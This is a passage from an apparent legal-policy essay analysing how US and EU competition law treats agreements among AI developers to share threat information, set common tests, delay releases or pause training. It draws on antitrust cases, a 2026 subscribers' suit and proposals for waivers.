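Private enforcement can even count against an agreement. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. Their guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, audited members' books, fined members who broke the rules and ran its own tribunals. The Supreme Court ruled against the scheme, partly because the guild had become "an extra-governmental agency" that made rules and punished violations.

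### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They have two main ways of deciding what is unreasonable.

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning automatically, whatever the companies' reasons for making them. These usually include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against the harm it does. Defendants usually win under this rule, so the court's choice of standard strongly affects the outcome.

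In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football, instead of condemning them automatically, because teams can't produce a league without agreeing on rules. Courts have also hesitated to automatically condemn unfamiliar arrangements. An agreement to pause AI development would be unfamiliar, but developers don't need one to produce AI models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees a considerable risk that a court would treat a contract to pause as an automatically illegal limit on output.

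A private plaintiff that wins can recover three times its loss. Suppose ten million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an unlawful slowdown made their service worth 5% less for a year. Each has lost $12, so the group has lost $120 million and can recover $360 million. The plaintiffs can collect the whole sum from one developer, which has no right to make the others contribute.

In the five-developer example, a developer whose signature brings the agreement into force gains 7 if everyone complies. If it expects antitrust claims to cost it more than 7, it won't sign, even if it trusts the others to comply. A developer that signs and then secretly cheats generally remains liable, because making the agreement is itself the offence. Antitrust law can therefore deter developers from joining without giving members any extra reason to comply.

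### Would safety count as a defence?

The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price for a job. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, so an industry couldn't defend itself by arguing that competition was dangerous. It reasoned similarly in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), telling the college sports association to take its arguments about wider social aims to Congress.

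Developers could defend a shared safety commitment by arguing that it benefits customers. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court reviewed an agreement among elite universities not to compete for students by offering larger scholarships. The court told the trial judge to consider the universities' claim that the agreement helped poorer students to attend. Developers could similarly argue that customers want safe models, so a safer model is a better product. That argument is stronger for testing, which improves something people can buy, than for a pause, which keeps a product from them.

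Felstead concedes that judges might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by test results, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers have to consider the cost of years of litigation even if they expect to win.

### Four arrangements

The legal risk varies a good deal with what the developers agree to do.

| Arrangement | Likely standard in an American court | Main legal danger |
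|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats | Rule of reason | Companies also reveal prices or release plans |
| Common testing standards | Rule of reason | Companies use the standard to exclude a rival |
| A joint delay in release | Possibly automatic illegality | Customers wait longer for better models |
| A limit on training | Possibly automatic illegality | Companies stop competing to improve their models |

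If OpenAI tells Google how criminals got past its filters, Google can fix the same weakness, and neither company has to sell less. The risk under competition law comes from other information they might disclose, such as a model's launch date. A warning that the model can write dangerous malware doesn't need to include that date. Sending training records to an auditor instead of to rivals would also reduce this risk.

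*Common testing standards.* In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead thinks such tests are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research and testing, and to organisations that develop standards. Companies that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss, which would reduce them in the earlier example from $360 million to $120 million.

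Companies can still use standards to shut out competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The steel makers claimed that plastic was unsafe, but it also threatened their sales. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in favor of the plastic conduit maker. An AI testing standard would be vulnerable to a similar challenge if the largest developers wrote it and only they could afford to pass.

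An agreement that nobody will release a new model before June looks like an ordinary limit on output. A short delay that forms part of a testing scheme is easier to defend. Suppose developers pool their experts to test each new model for biological risks, and agree that no one will release a model during the 14 days this takes. They could argue that the delay is reasonably necessary for a useful joint project. This argument is harder to make if the delay lasts for months after testing has finished, or if one developer's failed test stops the others from releasing models that passed.

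*A limit on training.* Agreements not to improve a product can also break the law. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled without a trial. A limit on training restricts research before a product exists, which makes the loss to customers harder to measure, but it also directly removes the competition that would have produced the product. Of the four arrangements, this is the one where developers most need a promise from their rivals, and it is probably the hardest to defend.

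### Can developers avoid making an agreement?

A company that slows down on its own doesn't violate Section 1, because it has made no agreement. Kaplan's suggestion that each developer individually adopt the same limits on perplexity is therefore legally safer than a contract between them, though no rival could enforce those limits.

The line between separate decisions and an agreement isn't always clear. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all of them in each letter, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The distributors did much of what it asked. The Supreme Court held that the government didn't have to prove a formal agreement, because the distributors had joined a scheme knowing that it depended on all of them.

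Public conditional promises carry some of this risk. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, has written that the company expects to slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably do the same. A plaintiff could argue that this statement was an offer and that a rival accepted it by later pausing. Felstead finds a similar problem in OpenAI's charter, which promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent.

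### The subscribers' suit

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions made a version of this argument on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, in a case called *Buist v. Anthropic*. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

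The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay calling for coordination as the proposal. The alleged acceptances include Elon Musk's post that "Dario is right" and Altman's statement that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier. For confirmation, they cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who said three days after the essay that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no leaked documents or confidential witnesses.

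The complaint also cites Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs treat the request as a sign that the companies understood the legal risk. They take Altman's reply that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption as a sign that the companies went ahead anyway. But a company can sensibly ask for legal protection before it agrees to anything, so the request is weak evidence that an agreement already existed.

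The companies' best defence is probably that they had settled so little. Agreeing that progress should slow leaves open how much to slow down and when. Altman's concrete promise was to admit outside evaluators, which doesn't reduce what OpenAI sells. The vagueness that would stop Anthropic from enforcing a promise against OpenAI may therefore help both companies in court, though a detailed contract to pause would remove that defence.

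The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay partly for a stream of improvements, so they are overcharged if the improvements slow while the price stays the same. According to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, the plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement is too recent to have affected the products yet. They want triple damages and an order to end the agreement.

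No court had tested these claims by 3 October. The companies had received the complaint but not responded, and no judge had allowed the plaintiffs to represent other subscribers. The companies' responses were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is scheduled for 23 December.

### Why it may be easier to sue against a commitment than for one

The subscribers object to rivals slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for rules. A collective commitment requires rivals to slow down together when the benefit comes only if enough of them take part.

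A customer who can prove that an agreement cost her $12 can sue under federal antitrust law and, if she wins damages, recover three times her loss plus her lawyers' fees. Someone who wants the developers to keep the same agreement usually has no contract to enforce and faces no imminent injury. A court order won by one group of customers could also end the agreement for everyone, including the people it was meant to protect.

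The subscribers still have a hard case. To calculate their loss, they would have to show how good a model would have become without the alleged agreement. Their claim could also be dismissed, as happened in an earlier suit. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed the antitrust claim of ChatGPT users who accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing.

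### Waivers, exemptions and guidance

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He thought officials could mediate the talks, or at least enable them without taking part. A narrow waiver would let developers work out what a safe common limit might be without giving them general permission to cooperate. But a waiver that covered only conversations wouldn't allow them to agree on a pause. If it came only from federal antitrust agencies, customers and state attorneys general could also still sue, and only Congress could reliably prevent that.

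Congress has made similar exceptions before. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that exchanged information about cyber threats. In 2025, the Law Reform Institute drafted a bill that would similarly protect companies that exchange information and assistance about the risks of frontier models, while letting the antitrust agencies seek orders against anticompetitive conduct. Felstead supports that approach for information sharing. However, the draft might not protect an agreement to pause training, because a promise to stop is not information and not clearly assistance.

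Felstead suggests amending the research act, which currently excludes limits on output, to allow only pauses that are linked to a specific danger and follow a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. A court would then apply the rule of reason, so the developers would still have to defend their agreement. They might also face the objection from *Professional Engineers*, unless Congress told judges to count safety as a benefit.

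Opponents of an exemption worry that the companies would use it for more than safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. Their suspicion has a sound economic basis, because a pause can keep the leading developer ahead and spare all the developers the expense of competing, whether or not it makes anyone safer. An exemption that covered any agreement with a safety purpose would be easy to abuse.

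The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put a question to antitrust experts in November. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought guidance would be easier to correct than a statute if technology made it outdated. A third preferred regulating AI itself, arguing that the major developers' incentives would not keep the public safe.

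The agencies used to offer such guidance. Their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors gave some protection to groups with no more than 20% of a market, and to research projects with at least three independent rivals. Frontier developers would probably have met neither condition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry into what should replace them.

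Developers could also describe a proposed agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department can say that it intends to sue, that it doesn't, or that it won't reveal its intentions. A statement that it doesn't intend to sue reflects only its present plans, and private plaintiffs can still sue. That may be enough reassurance for agreements to share threat information or use common tests, which courts would probably allow anyway. Guidance alone wouldn't solve the problem for an agreement to pause, because the risk that courts would treat it as automatically illegal is too high.

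### What difference would the government's involvement make?

If a law required every developer to pause, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Felstead regards such a law as the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Weaker forms of government involvement give less protection from competition law, and some give none.

| What the government does | Effect on developers that pause |
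|---|---|
| Receives a joint request for a law | Protects the request, but not a private pause |
| Encourages or informally approves a pause | No protection |
| Sponsors a formal agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence, if the developers follow the act's rules |
| Authorises and actively supervises a pause under state law | Protection from federal antitrust law |
| Requires a pause by law | No unlawful agreement |

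Informal government approval does not exempt companies from antitrust law, though they may believe it does. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about their scheme and approved of it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. President Trump's signature on the White House accord would therefore not protect the six companies if they agreed to delay models at their regular meetings on standards.

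Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is more promising. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement wouldn't achieve the same purpose. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act for an agreement meant to get more medical supplies to hospitals during the pandemic. The government is much less certain to be able to use it for an agreement that has companies produce less.

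A state could also exempt an agreement between developers from federal antitrust law. Under *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the state must clearly adopt a policy that restricts competition and actively supervise how companies carry it out. California could in principle authorise a pause and have officials review its terms. A federal law that overrode state rules on frontier AI could remove that option.

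### Competition law in Europe

American developers that sell in Europe also have to comply with European competition law, which gives somewhat more weight to benefits for society than American law does. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. It makes an exception if an agreement produces improvements, gives consumers a fair share of the benefits, restricts competition no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate it.

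In 2000, the European Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop producing and importing their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefit. Under its 2023 guidelines, benefits to society count if they substantially reach the product's buyers. This would help AI developers justify a safety agreement, because a catastrophe would harm their subscribers too. But in 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete over cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement, and a developer that regretted joining an unlawful pause might do the same.

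### Could anyone enforce an unlawful agreement?

Suppose developer A breaks a contract to pause and developer C sues. A could reply that the contract was illegal. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), a steel company had promised to pay into union benefit funds when it bought coal from certain producers. The Supreme Court held that the company could argue in its defense that the promise broke antitrust law, and that courts couldn't enforce the promise if it did. The developer most tempted to race would therefore have the strongest reason to argue that the pause was an illegal cartel.

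Arbitration wouldn't reliably avoid this problem. Under the New York Convention, courts can refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with their country's public policy, and the EU's highest court held in *Eco Swiss v. Benetton* (1999) that Article 101 counts as public policy. A safety trustee acting for the public would probably face the same problem, because someone who claims under other parties' contract is generally subject to any defence that applies to the contract.

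Deposits and release clauses can take effect without a court order, but they don't make an unlawful agreement lawful. If the agreement breaches competition law, a developer that lost its deposit could sue to recover it, and customers could claim damages from every signatory.

A court may enforce some parts of an unlawful arrangement. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), a buyer refused to pay for onions because the sale was part of an alleged scheme to keep prices up. The Supreme Court made the buyer pay, since he had received the onions and the price was fair. By the same reasoning, an auditor could probably collect its fee for tests it had already run. If developers put testing, incident reports and the pause in separate contracts, a court could more easily strike down the pause and leave the other duties in force.
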